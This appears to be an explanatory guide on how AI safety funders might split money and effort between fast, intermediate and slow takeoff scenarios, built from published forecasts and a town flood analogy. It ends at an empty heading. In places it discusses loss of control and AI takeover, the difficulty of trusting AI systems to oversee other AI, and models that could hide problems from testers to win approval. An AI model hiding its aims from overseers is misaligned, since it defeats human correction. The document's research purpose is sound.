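# How to divide AI safety money and effort between fast and slow takeoff scenarios

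## What takeoff scenarios are and who divides the effort

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as people losing control of AI systems or a small group using them to seize power. Planning in the field depends on how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research itself, which nobody knows. Writers on the subject use the word takeoff for the period from AI that can automate AI research to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. A takeoff is fast if it lasts less than a year, intermediate if it lasts one to five years, and slow if it lasts longer. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms on existing chips and the improved systems make the next improvements sooner.

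Takeoff speed matters to anyone giving money or time, because a project that is very valuable at one speed can be almost worthless at another. A licensing law that takes four years to write, pass and staff could shape a slow takeoff. If legislators began work on it on the first day of a fast takeoff, it would come into force years after the takeoff had ended.

### Takeoff and timelines

A timeline forecasts when AI that can automate AI research will arrive. The takeoff starts at that point, and much of the published forecasting stops there. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in 2026. Its model covers the time to an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher, but not the time from there to superintelligence, so a funder would be wrong to read the 2032 date as a sign of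 a fast takeoff.

Two people can agree on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can do at a desk) will arrive and disagree completely about the takeoff. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay for Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI very soon but also expect a slow takeoff, in which AGI takes a very long time to transform the physical world.

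Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never reach superintelligence. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the human cortex, in "probably 5–25 years". He guesses that once that AI does anything impressive, it would take zero to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. His takeoff scenario does not require AI that automates research.

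These two pairs of views call for different spending. Under the pair Cotra describes, there is little time before takeoff and plenty during it, so a funder can wait to see what problems real systems cause and then pay people to fix them. Under Byrnes's, nearly all the useful work has to happen before takeoff. Timelines and takeoff speed are probably not independent, though. Cotra says in a footnote that anyone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect it to start later.

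### What published figures measure

Estimates of takeoff speed rarely use the same start and end points. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI progress into milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, which replaces the entire coding staff of a project that is trying to build AGI. Next is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. This is roughly where takeoff as defined above begins. The next milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. The paper's takeoff probabilities cover the interval from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which starts earlier and ends later than the one defined here.

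Writers also use the labels differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. They would call a three-year takeoff slow, though it is intermediate in the bands above. Cotra's "slow" view, in which the world becomes unrecognizable within years, also falls mostly in the intermediate band.

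Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by how smoothly growth accelerates. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes him, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to calling this slow, since a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one. AI starts contributing to AI progress earlier in a smooth takeoff. In the bands used here, "slow" refers only to how long takeoff lasts.

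In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson separates how quickly AI's abilities grow (capabilities takeoff) from how quickly its effects grow (impact takeoff). The distinction matters for who would notice a takeoff, because the bands measure abilities and people outside AI companies mostly see effects.

### Living through each speed

In a fast takeoff, employees of the company where it happened would notice first. Companies use their newest systems internally before selling them, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside seeing it. (The group includes OpenAI and Anthropic staff and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.) Physical signs would also come late. In Cotra's description of the fast view, physical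 technology hardly changes during the software explosion, and then centuries of invention arrive in months or less.

A takeoff of a few months could begin and end while some institutions were making a single decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, closed its 2026 grant rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. The research group Forethought similarly argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that by default there would be no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

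It is harder to judge whether AI systems could do the safety work themselves before the takeoff ended. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, says every major AI company plans to have them do it. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present computing capacity could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at something like today's running costs. But the AI systems' work would be hard to trust, because nobody has a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. A misaligned system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could also corrupt its successors. Some protective work is hard to speed up as well. AI might speed up the design of a vaccine as much as the design of a virus, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.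 In Byrnes's version, AI could help even less, because the dangerous kind would reach superintelligence before anyone had put it to work on anything.

In the intermediate takeoff Cotra describes, AI cannot speed itself up enough through software alone. It also has to automate the physical side of its own production, so physical technology changes noticeably even before AI can do all of a scientist's work. People outside the AI companies, including customers, workers and finance ministries, would see this happening. A government would have time to pass a budget, hold an election and perhaps pass a law, but hardly time to negotiate a treaty unless diplomats had already started on it. Safety researchers could study one generation of AI before relying on it to help check the next, and could repeat this several times. AI labor would therefore be more promising for safety work than in a fast takeoff,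 provided that companies wait for the checks.

Almost everyone would be aware of a slow takeoff for years while it happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that public concern could match or exceed concern about climate change, and that total safety work could grow perhaps hundreds of times over. Researchers would also know much better what kind of system they were trying to make safe. Competitors would have time to catch up with the leader, so one project would be less likely to end up with all the power. But a long takeoff would also give a profitable industry years to resist rules.

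A slow takeoff could still bring drastic change. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends, rather than forecasts, a path on which the United States and China agree to hold back an intelligence explosion so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios he wants the transition to last "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). Even on that path, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

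### Who decides

The field's portfolio, meaning how its total effort is divided among these scenarios, is the sum of choices that separate people make for their own reasons, with nobody assigning shares for the field as a whole.

Large foundations control most of the philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it usually finds grantees through its own research. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its concerns include biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. It has no application route for AI safety work, according to the continually updated edition of the bulletin on the grant platform Manifund. Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy design giving strategies for rich individuals and direct most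 of their money through recommendations. Smaller funds exist mainly to make grants quickly, and Manifund's own grantmakers can pay out in days.

None of the aims that the bulletin lists for these funders mentions takeoff speed, but their grants still divide money between fast and slow scenarios. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI and off-switches, which help only if governments have time to impose them before they are needed. A grant for a tool that companies could adopt next month does not depend on governments having that time.

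Company safety teams have access to the newest systems while they are still internal, which no foundation can buy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also fund independent research through the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which pools their money with that of philanthropists. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models and fund research with public money. Advocacy groups choose which few requests to make to legislators.

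Research nonprofits choose their projects after funders have chosen which nonprofits to support. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. None of these funders alone determines what FAR.AI works on, and any of them could cut its funding because the others had contributed.

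Individuals also divide the effort when they choose where to work. Alumni of the fellowships and other programs at GovAI, a research institute for AI policy, went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*. Someone at Google DeepMind is well placed if takeoff is fast and hidden, while someone at the Senate needs it to last long enough to pass a bill.

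### A town with two kinds of flood

To illustrate the terms people use when they divide effort, suppose a small town lies where a steep creek meets a wide river. A storm in the hills can send a flash flood down the creek within an hour, while snowmelt raises the river over ten days. The town council has money for a few projects and does not know which flood will come next.

The council's credence in each flood is the probability it assigns to that flood, say 30% for the creek and 70% for the river. Leverage is how much good an extra unit of money does if that flood happens. When the river rises, neighbors fill sandbags and the county sends pumps, so an extra $10,000 spent beforehand saves perhaps three more houses. When the creek floods, nobody has time to help, and $10,000 spent beforehand on a siren and a wider culvert saves ten. Multiplying credence by leverage gives 3 houses for the creek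 (0.3 × 10) and 2.1 for the river (0.7 × 3). The first $10,000 should therefore go to the creek, even though the council thinks that flood is less likely.

Diminishing returns mean that each further dollar spent on a problem achieves less than the last. A second $10,000 on the creek pays for a siren where most households can already hear one. It saves five houses in a flood, or 1.5 on average, so the river is now the better buy.

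The first siren is a hedge, meaning effort the council puts into the creek in case its favored forecast is wrong. A reserve is money it holds back until the upstream gauge starts to climb. A reserve lets the council rent pumps once it knows where the water is heading. This is valuable against the river but useless against the creek, because nobody can rent and install a pump within the hour.

The comparison fails in two ways. No AI takeoff has happened, so probability estimates about it rest on arguments and models rather than on decades of records like the town's. Governments and companies can also partly choose the speed of a takeoff, while the town cannot choose its flood. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that technical researchers may plan as if takeoff will be fast, but they call it a mistake to choose an overall strategy that way, because the strategy may itself change the speed.

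### The decisions ahead

Anyone who divides money, staff or political effort between these cases has to estimate how likely each takeoff speed is and what extra effort would achieve at each one. Those estimates give a split, as they did for the town, though the numbers are much shakier. Funders then have to decide how much to spend now, how much to hold in reserve, and which organizations to fund. People who work in those organizations have to decide whether to specialize in one scenario or keep skills that serve several, and advocates face the same problem when they choose between proposals for a sudden takeoff and proposals for a gradual one. The last steps are to look for grants and assets that would fail together because they rest on the same assumption, and to check whether the field's money and hiring have followed its own forecasts.

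## Setting a probability for each takeoff scenario

Funders have to base their probabilities on a handful of published forecasts of AI progress, and hardly any two of these measure the same period. They need to convert the forecasts into three probabilities that add up to 100%, for takeoffs lasting under one year, one to five years, and more than five years.

The fast share is the probability that the period being forecast lasts no more than one year. The intermediate share is the probability that it lasts no more than five years, minus the fast share, and the slow share is the remainder. If the forecaster didn't publish figures for one and five years, they can be estimated from the durations on either side. The forecaster's start and end points may differ from those of the takeoff period defined earlier, so the last step is to consider how the shares would change if they matched.

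An easy mistake is to set a probability for a takeoff scenario without saying how long the takeoff lasts. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarized by the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. So someone who expects a "moderate" takeoff in Bostrom's sense might mean eight months or four years. Changing the definition can also change one person's estimate. In a 2021 discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave 70% to a sudden takeoff, then added that he would say about 85% if the discussion group measured takeoff by world output.

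### Christiano's output test

In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. Anyone could check this against economic statistics, but the definition doesn't provide takeoff lengths that could be grouped into ranges.

The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses arithmetic to show how quick a "slow" takeoff can be. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year, and call human output 100. World output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1 and the total was a little under 100, since human output was also growing. The takeoff counts as slow because the total had already doubled over those four years, yet AI went from 1%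 of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was about 12, and the takeoff would count as fast because no four-year doubling would have come before it.

In 2021, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff by this test at about 30%, which leaves 70% for a slow one. Much of that 70% probably belongs in the intermediate band rather than the over-five-years band. Some of it could even be fast, because AI abilities might go from automating research to superhuman within a few months of the five years in the example.

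The test also doesn't cover futures in which output never doubles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that AI could cause human extinction, expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI killed everyone. His colleague Rob Bensinger pointed out that for the slow outcome to happen, AI must be able to transform the economy well before it can end the world, it must then take more than four years to become superintelligent, and companies and regulators must let the transformation happen. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would give a 5% probability to a gradual takeoff, 80% to a sudden one and 15% to something else. The three bands don't include "something else", so the probabilities below assume that a takeoff begins at some point and runs to its end.

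### Forecasts that give durations

Davidson's 2023 forecast measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, he estimated a probability of about 25% that takeoff takes under a year, 50% that it takes under three years, 80% that it takes under ten, and about 40% that it takes more than five. These estimates directly give about 25% for a fast takeoff (under a year), 35% for an intermediate one (one to five years) and 40% for a slow one (more than five years).

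Davidson warned that these numbers were not robust because they depend heavily on how much computation it takes to train AGI. If AGI needed only a hundred-thousandth of his median guess, his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year would rise from 25% to 40%.

The shares also depend on which start and end points are used to measure takeoff. For the time between AI being able to do 20% and 100% of the tasks in AI research, Davidson gave about 10% to under a year, 30% to under three years and 70% to under ten. This span is longer than the one for all cognitive work because he expects AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, and progress would be faster. The five-year figure has to be interpolated between three and ten years. One reasonable method assumes that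 each equal percentage increase in duration adds the same probability. Five years then lies 42% of the way from three to ten, since ln(5/3) ÷ ln(10/3) = 0.42. The five-year figure is 30% plus 42% of the 40-point gap, or 47%, and the shares are 10% fast, 37% intermediate and 53% slow.

Davidson's 53% is about the period before AI can do all of AI research. Takeoff, as defined earlier, begins at the end of that period, so a funder would be wrong to use 53% as his probability of a slow takeoff. His best guess was that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower. Most of the long wait in his forecast comes before takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares his forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski down safely.

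The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the Automated Coder milestone. In its model, automating coding soon stops helping much, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. After that, takeoff speed depends mainly on whether AI's skill at choosing experiments and learning from them (its "research taste") improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The length of a takeoff depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. Suppose AI takes six months to double the speed of research for the first time. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is roughly the median assumption behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 13 years. The project's newer model has a median of 1.2 when only research taste is improving. But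 the doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Takeoffs in the model are somewhat faster than these calculations imply because computing power also grows.

Eli Lifland, who works on the project's forecasts, started from the model's 26% for superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% by judgment, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and partly because a company with vast amounts of AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he gave a median of two years for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten, perhaps a bit more. Applied to Lifland's written figures, the interpolation used for Davidson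 gives 49% at two years, close to his median, and 68% at five years. The shares are therefore 30% fast, 38% intermediate and 32% slow.

This span ends too late, at superintelligence. Lifland's median from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, the project's name for AI that matches the best human experts, is about 1.25 years. If the whole distribution shrinks in proportion to the median, from 2 years to 1.25, the one-year and five-year cutoffs on the shorter span correspond to 1.6 and 8 years on the longer one. The shares become 43% fast, 33% intermediate and 24% slow. The shorter span still starts too early, at automated coding rather than automated research, so a span starting at automated research would probably put even more probability in the fast band.

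Subtracting one median date from another does not give a reliable takeoff length, because medians of distributions with long tails do not add up. Lifland warned against this in the interview. His median dates for the two milestones were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the project's headline figure as 18 months from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The figure assumes full speed, with no regulation and no change in how a company divides its computing power. It falls in the intermediate band, but a single figure doesn't give probabilities for the fast or slow bands. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who tolerates up to 12 months of delay could stretch the takeoff to 30 months, which is still intermediate. The same 12-month delay would move a nine-month takeoff out of the fast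 band. A funder therefore needs to know whether a forecaster's probabilities already allow for deliberate slowing.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) concludes that software progress alone could plausibly make AI improve faster and faster, even if the supply of chips stays fixed from the day AI can fully automate AI research. This is a good reason to keep the probability of a fast takeoff well above zero, but the paper's conclusion doesn't specify that probability or how long the takeoff would last. A related model by Davidson and Houlden rests mainly on how quickly the computation needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen. Its results are in units of extra parallel workers, which the AI Futures Project considers a less natural measure than research taste.

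### Choosing three numbers

The table shows the four conversions, in percent.

| Forecast | Start and end of the clock | Fast | Intermediate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, whole economy | AI able to do 20% to 100% of cognitive work | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Davidson, AI research | AI able to do 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 10 | 37 | 53 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder to superintelligence | 30 | 38 | 32 |
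| Lifland, rescaled | Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI | 43 | 33 | 24 |

The rescaled Lifland row comes closest to the takeoff defined earlier. But it rests on one person's judgment about a process nobody has seen, and on a model that his colleague Kokotajlo trusted less for takeoff speeds than for timelines. It therefore seems wise to pull the row toward equal shares by averaging it with one third for each band, which gives 38% fast, 33% intermediate and 29% slow. Someone who trusts Lifland more, or who expects governments to force a pause, has reason to choose other weights. These forecasts alone don't justify putting as little as 5% or as much as 90% in one band.

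*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, advises planners to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected. It points out that defense planners do not wait to agree on the odds of a war before planning for it. It also found that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organization, often reach very different conclusions. This disagreement is a good reason not to argue over whether a probability is 38% or 35%. But a foundation with a fixed budget implies probabilities whenever it approves one grant and declines another, and its staff can only debate those probabilities if they are written down.

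### How the forecasts have moved since 2020

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed more, and more visibly, than the probabilities people assign to takeoff scenarios. In 2020 Cotra estimated the computation needed to train something like a human brain and, from that, a median date of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. By 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same survey's estimate for full automation of labor was 2116. None of these figures is an estimate of how long takeoff would last.

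The record on takeoff speed is a few people's statements, made at particular dates. On September 14, 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky met on Discord to work out why they disagreed. *miri conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes both positions. Christiano expected investment and abilities to grow continuously, so that the world would already look very strange when AGI arrived. Yudkowsky expected a sudden shift. Around the time of that debate, the probabilities people gave for a fast takeoff ranged from Christiano's 30% to a guess of 80% for Yudkowsky.

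Two years later, Davidson argued that progress could be continuous, with no sudden jump, and still be very fast. Even if it was continuous, he gave takeoff about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year and about a 60% chance of lasting less than five. Astral Codex Ten called "slow takeoff" a misnomer for his view. Some of the shift toward gradualism in these years was toward expecting smoother progress, without expecting a correspondingly longer takeoff.

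Attention returned to fast takeoff in 2025. Forethought published a paper on software feedback in March, and in April *AI 2027* told a story in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland said the size of the response to *AI 2027* was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

On December 30, 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with a slower median takeoff than its earlier forecast for *AI 2027*. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the earlier median. Most of the change came from a new way of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other skills. The project's median date for automated coding also moved three to five years later, mostly because it corrected how the model handled AI's help with research.

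Timelines shortened again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and reported that Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also came forward by about a year and a half. Because both milestones moved by similar amounts, their view of takeoff speed probably changed little. A funder who increased the share for fast takeoff because of this news would have been responding to a change in timelines.

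### Evidence from 2026

Most of the reasons Kokotajlo gave for his update concern coding. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a given reliability. The time horizons of new models stayed on the steep trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after release.

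Staff at AI companies report that AI already speeds up their research, and some of them predict that automated AI research will come sooner than Kokotajlo expects. He gives those predictions only a little weight, since many other researchers expect it to take longer. The AI Futures Project wrote in December that the size of the speedup was unclear but probably not zero. METR's 2032 forecast assumes that AI did between a quarter and a half of AI research work in January 2026. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so those shares mean a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times. METR chose this range as an input for its model, so a funder should not quote it as a measurement.

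The formula also shows why a modest speedup today is poor evidence against a fast takeoff. Automating three quarters of the work instead of half raises the speed from 2 times to 4, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 times to 100. Most of the acceleration would come at the end, unless researchers had to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. How much they would have to wait is one of the main disagreements between people who expect a fast takeoff and people who don't.

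2026 has produced little direct evidence on that dispute. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the most important unknown is how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and that essentially nobody had studied this in public. He suggested testing how well AI systems predict the results of experiments. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not expect the next year to bring much evidence on takeoff speed, because the disagreements were about how to model it. Funders can use progress on coding tasks to judge how close the start of takeoff is, but they can learn much less from it about what happens afterwards.

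Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders might also miss the relevant evidence when it comes. Kokotajlo worried that METR might stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost ever more to build and to test on people. If so, nobody outside the companies could tell whether a steady trend had begun to accelerate sharply. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to track automation in a format they could later share. They suggest that planners revisit any plan built on a long timeline if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. A funder could revisit its takeoff probabilities at the same point.

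### Combining timelines and speed

The three shares don't yet account for when takeoff starts. Funders need to know both the speed and the date, because a fast takeoff in 2028 leaves much less time to prepare than one in 2040. Multiplying separate probabilities for speed and date would be wrong, because the two probably depend on some of the same facts.

If AI research is easy to automate, takeoff starts sooner and runs faster, because AI speeds up progress both before and after it takes over the work. In the AI Futures Project's model, doublings accelerate at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of this link between early and fast takeoff comes from the project's assumption that coding skill and research taste improve together.

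Growth in computing power also makes a fast takeoff more likely if AI arrives early. METR's model assumes that computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and then more and more slowly. AI that learned to automate research in 2028 would therefore have much faster-growing computing power than AI that did so in 2045. A long wait would also be a sign that human-level AI is hard to build, and Davidson could hardly get a takeoff of more than ten years out of his model without assuming that it is extremely hard.

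Kokotajlo doubts the link and argues that a late takeoff could be extremely fast. If timelines are long, he says, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by the time someone finds the right method. The first version of that method will probably use this computing power wastefully, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. Byrnes expects a takeoff of this kind, in which a new type of AI leaps almost at once to superintelligence.

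The table below therefore uses a weaker link between the date of automation and takeoff speed than the AI Futures Project's model. Its rows give a 35% chance that AI can automate AI research by the end of 2029, 35% that this happens from 2030 to 2035, and 30% that it happens later. The median is mid-2032, which is close to METR's forecast and later than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder, as expected, since automated coding comes first. The columns add up to the takeoff shares chosen above. The cells assume that the chance of a fast takeoff is about 50% if automation comes by 2029, 37% if it comes from 2030 to 2035, and 25% if it comes later, while the chance of a slow takeoff rises from 17% to 28% to 44%. Those percentages are judgments, and the cells are rounded to whole numbers.

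| AI can automate AI research | Fast | Intermediate | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2029 | 17 | 12 | 6 | 35 |
| 2030 to 2035 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 35 |
| After 2035 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 30 |
| Total | 38 | 33 | 29 | 100 |

If date and speed were independent, the early and fast cell would hold 13% instead of 17%, and the late and slow cell 9% instead of 13%. Someone persuaded by Kokotajlo's argument could move four points out of each of those cells to make date and speed independent, or move more and make late takeoffs more likely to be fast than early ones. Either change would leave the totals for date and speed the same.

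A funder can also use the table to update these probabilities as time passes. Suppose 2030 arrives and AI still cannot automate AI research. The top row drops out and 65 points remain, of which 21 are fast, 21 intermediate and 23 slow. Dividing by 65 gives about 32%, 32% and 35%. The fast share has fallen from 38% without any new argument about takeoff. It would have stayed at 38% if takeoff speed were independent of when AI automates AI research.

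## Estimating what extra effort achieves in each scenario

The town council could estimate leverage by counting the houses a siren would save. Nobody can count anything similar for AI, so people break leverage into parts and argue about each separately.

For work that aims to prevent a catastrophe, such as AI systems taking control away from people, leverage is a product:

leverage = cut in the risk × value of the future if the catastrophe does not happen

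The amount by which extra effort reduces the risk in a scenario depends on how large the risk is to begin with, how much work other people will do on it anyway, and how readily the problem yields to more work. This estimate leaves out the probability a funder assigns to the scenario, because the funder multiplies by it afterwards. Lowering the estimate because the scenario seems unlikely counts that probability twice.

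### Work that others will do anyway

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes that when nobody knows how difficult a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Suppose alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds a third to the chance of success. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 also adds a third, but takes a hundred times as much work. The value of one more researcher-year is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is the total number of researcher-years completed by the deadline.

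A year earlier, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, had applied similar reasoning directly to takeoff speed. They think the surge of safety work during a slow takeoff could be far larger than the work before it and several times more valuable per hour. A fast takeoff leaves no time for that surge, so work done today would be a much larger share of the total. If the total were 2 units of work in a fast takeoff and 200 in a slow one, the 1/x rule would make an extra unit 100 times as valuable in the fast case. Someone who thought a fast takeoff only 5% likely would still do better to prepare for it (0.05 × 100 = 5, against 0.95 × 1 = 0.95).

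Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply this reasoning only to technical research. They illustrate the danger of extending it to strategy with neuromorphic AI, meaning AI modeled closely on the brain. Someone who took a fast takeoff for granted would oppose neuromorphic AI, since a brain-like system would probably be harder to understand and control. But a system that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They suggest that this may be reason enough to prefer neuromorphic AI. They also worry that publicizing the dangers of self-improving AI could inspire developers to build it.

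The estimate for a project that can change takeoff speed therefore needs an extra term. Suppose a slow takeoff ends well 85% of the time and a fast one 65% of the time (both numbers are invented). A project that lowers the probability of a fast takeoff by one percentage point raises the chance of a good ending by 0.2 percentage points. An analyst who assumed takeoff would be fast would record that benefit as zero.

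Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that takeoff speed affects who does most of the alignment research. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the risk of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it do most of the work. In a slow one, many alignment problems appear early, in commercial systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies work on them for their own reasons. People who worry about catastrophe should then look for the parts that companies would leave unsolved. A funder therefore has to estimate how much work others will do on each problem. For example, companies might spend billions on stopping chatbots from giving customers false information and very little on models that hide their aims from testers.

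One person who replied to Shlegeris doubted that a slow takeoff would make the danger more obvious. Developers train models on human approval, and a model can win approval either by avoiding problems or by hiding them. Companies would see no sign of the hidden problems, so they would have little commercial reason to look for them. If that is right, the extra work done in a slow takeoff would be less relevant than Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect, and the gap in leverage between the two speeds would be smaller.

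### Work that takes years however many people join

Another person replied to Shlegeris that research needs calendar time as well as people. If takeoff lasts N years and the necessary research takes N + 1, the research comes too late even when N is large. The solution also has to reach everyone with a supercomputer, and ideas spread at very different rates. Mathematicians often accept a correct proof within months, but evolution and plate tectonics took decades to be generally accepted. One participant said that concern about biased algorithms became close to a consensus among AI researchers in about five years. The objector answered that the field still had nothing like the settled, compulsory rules that bridge builders follow.

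In a 2014 essay on when to do work on existential risks, Ord gave one reason to start early, which he called serial depth: some work has stages that must follow one another. He was less certain of this factor than of the others he discussed, because the examples he knew from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most. He also gave a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk, someone might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easy.

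To estimate whether a project will finish in time to help, a funder has to know when takeoff starts as well as how long it lasts. Suppose a project begins now, in late 2026, and takes six years. If a fast takeoff begins in 2030, it is over by 2031 and the project finishes too late to be of any use. If a slow takeoff begins in 2030, it lasts until at least 2035 and the project finishes in time. If takeoff begins in 2038, the project finishes in time at either speed.

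In 2017, a reader raised a different doubt in the comments on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Effective Altruism Forum essay. The chance of success might follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. If a fast takeoff leaves so little time that the field is still on the first flat part, an extra researcher achieves almost nothing. A respondent argued that this calls for a modest adjustment, because no argument about the problem's difficulty is robust enough to justify a narrow range of guesses. The respondent added that the curve is plausible if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, in which case extra work may do the most good near the left-hand end.

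Whether extra effort achieves more in a fast or a slow takeoff depends on how confident researchers are about the problem's difficulty. For example, on an S-curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of total work), 100 units of work might give a 50% chance of success. If researchers are very unsure how hard the problem is, the curve is gentle, and a single unit might give about a 2% chance. A second unit then adds about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for an extra unit after the first 100. If researchers are confident that the problem is hard, the curve is steeper, and a single unit might give a 0.03% chance. A second unit then adds only 0.06 points, compared with 0.4 points for an extra unit after the first 100. So the argument for concentrating on a fast takeoff is strongest while nobody knows how hard the problem is, and it weakens as evidence accumulates that the problem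 is hard.

### Estimates that flip

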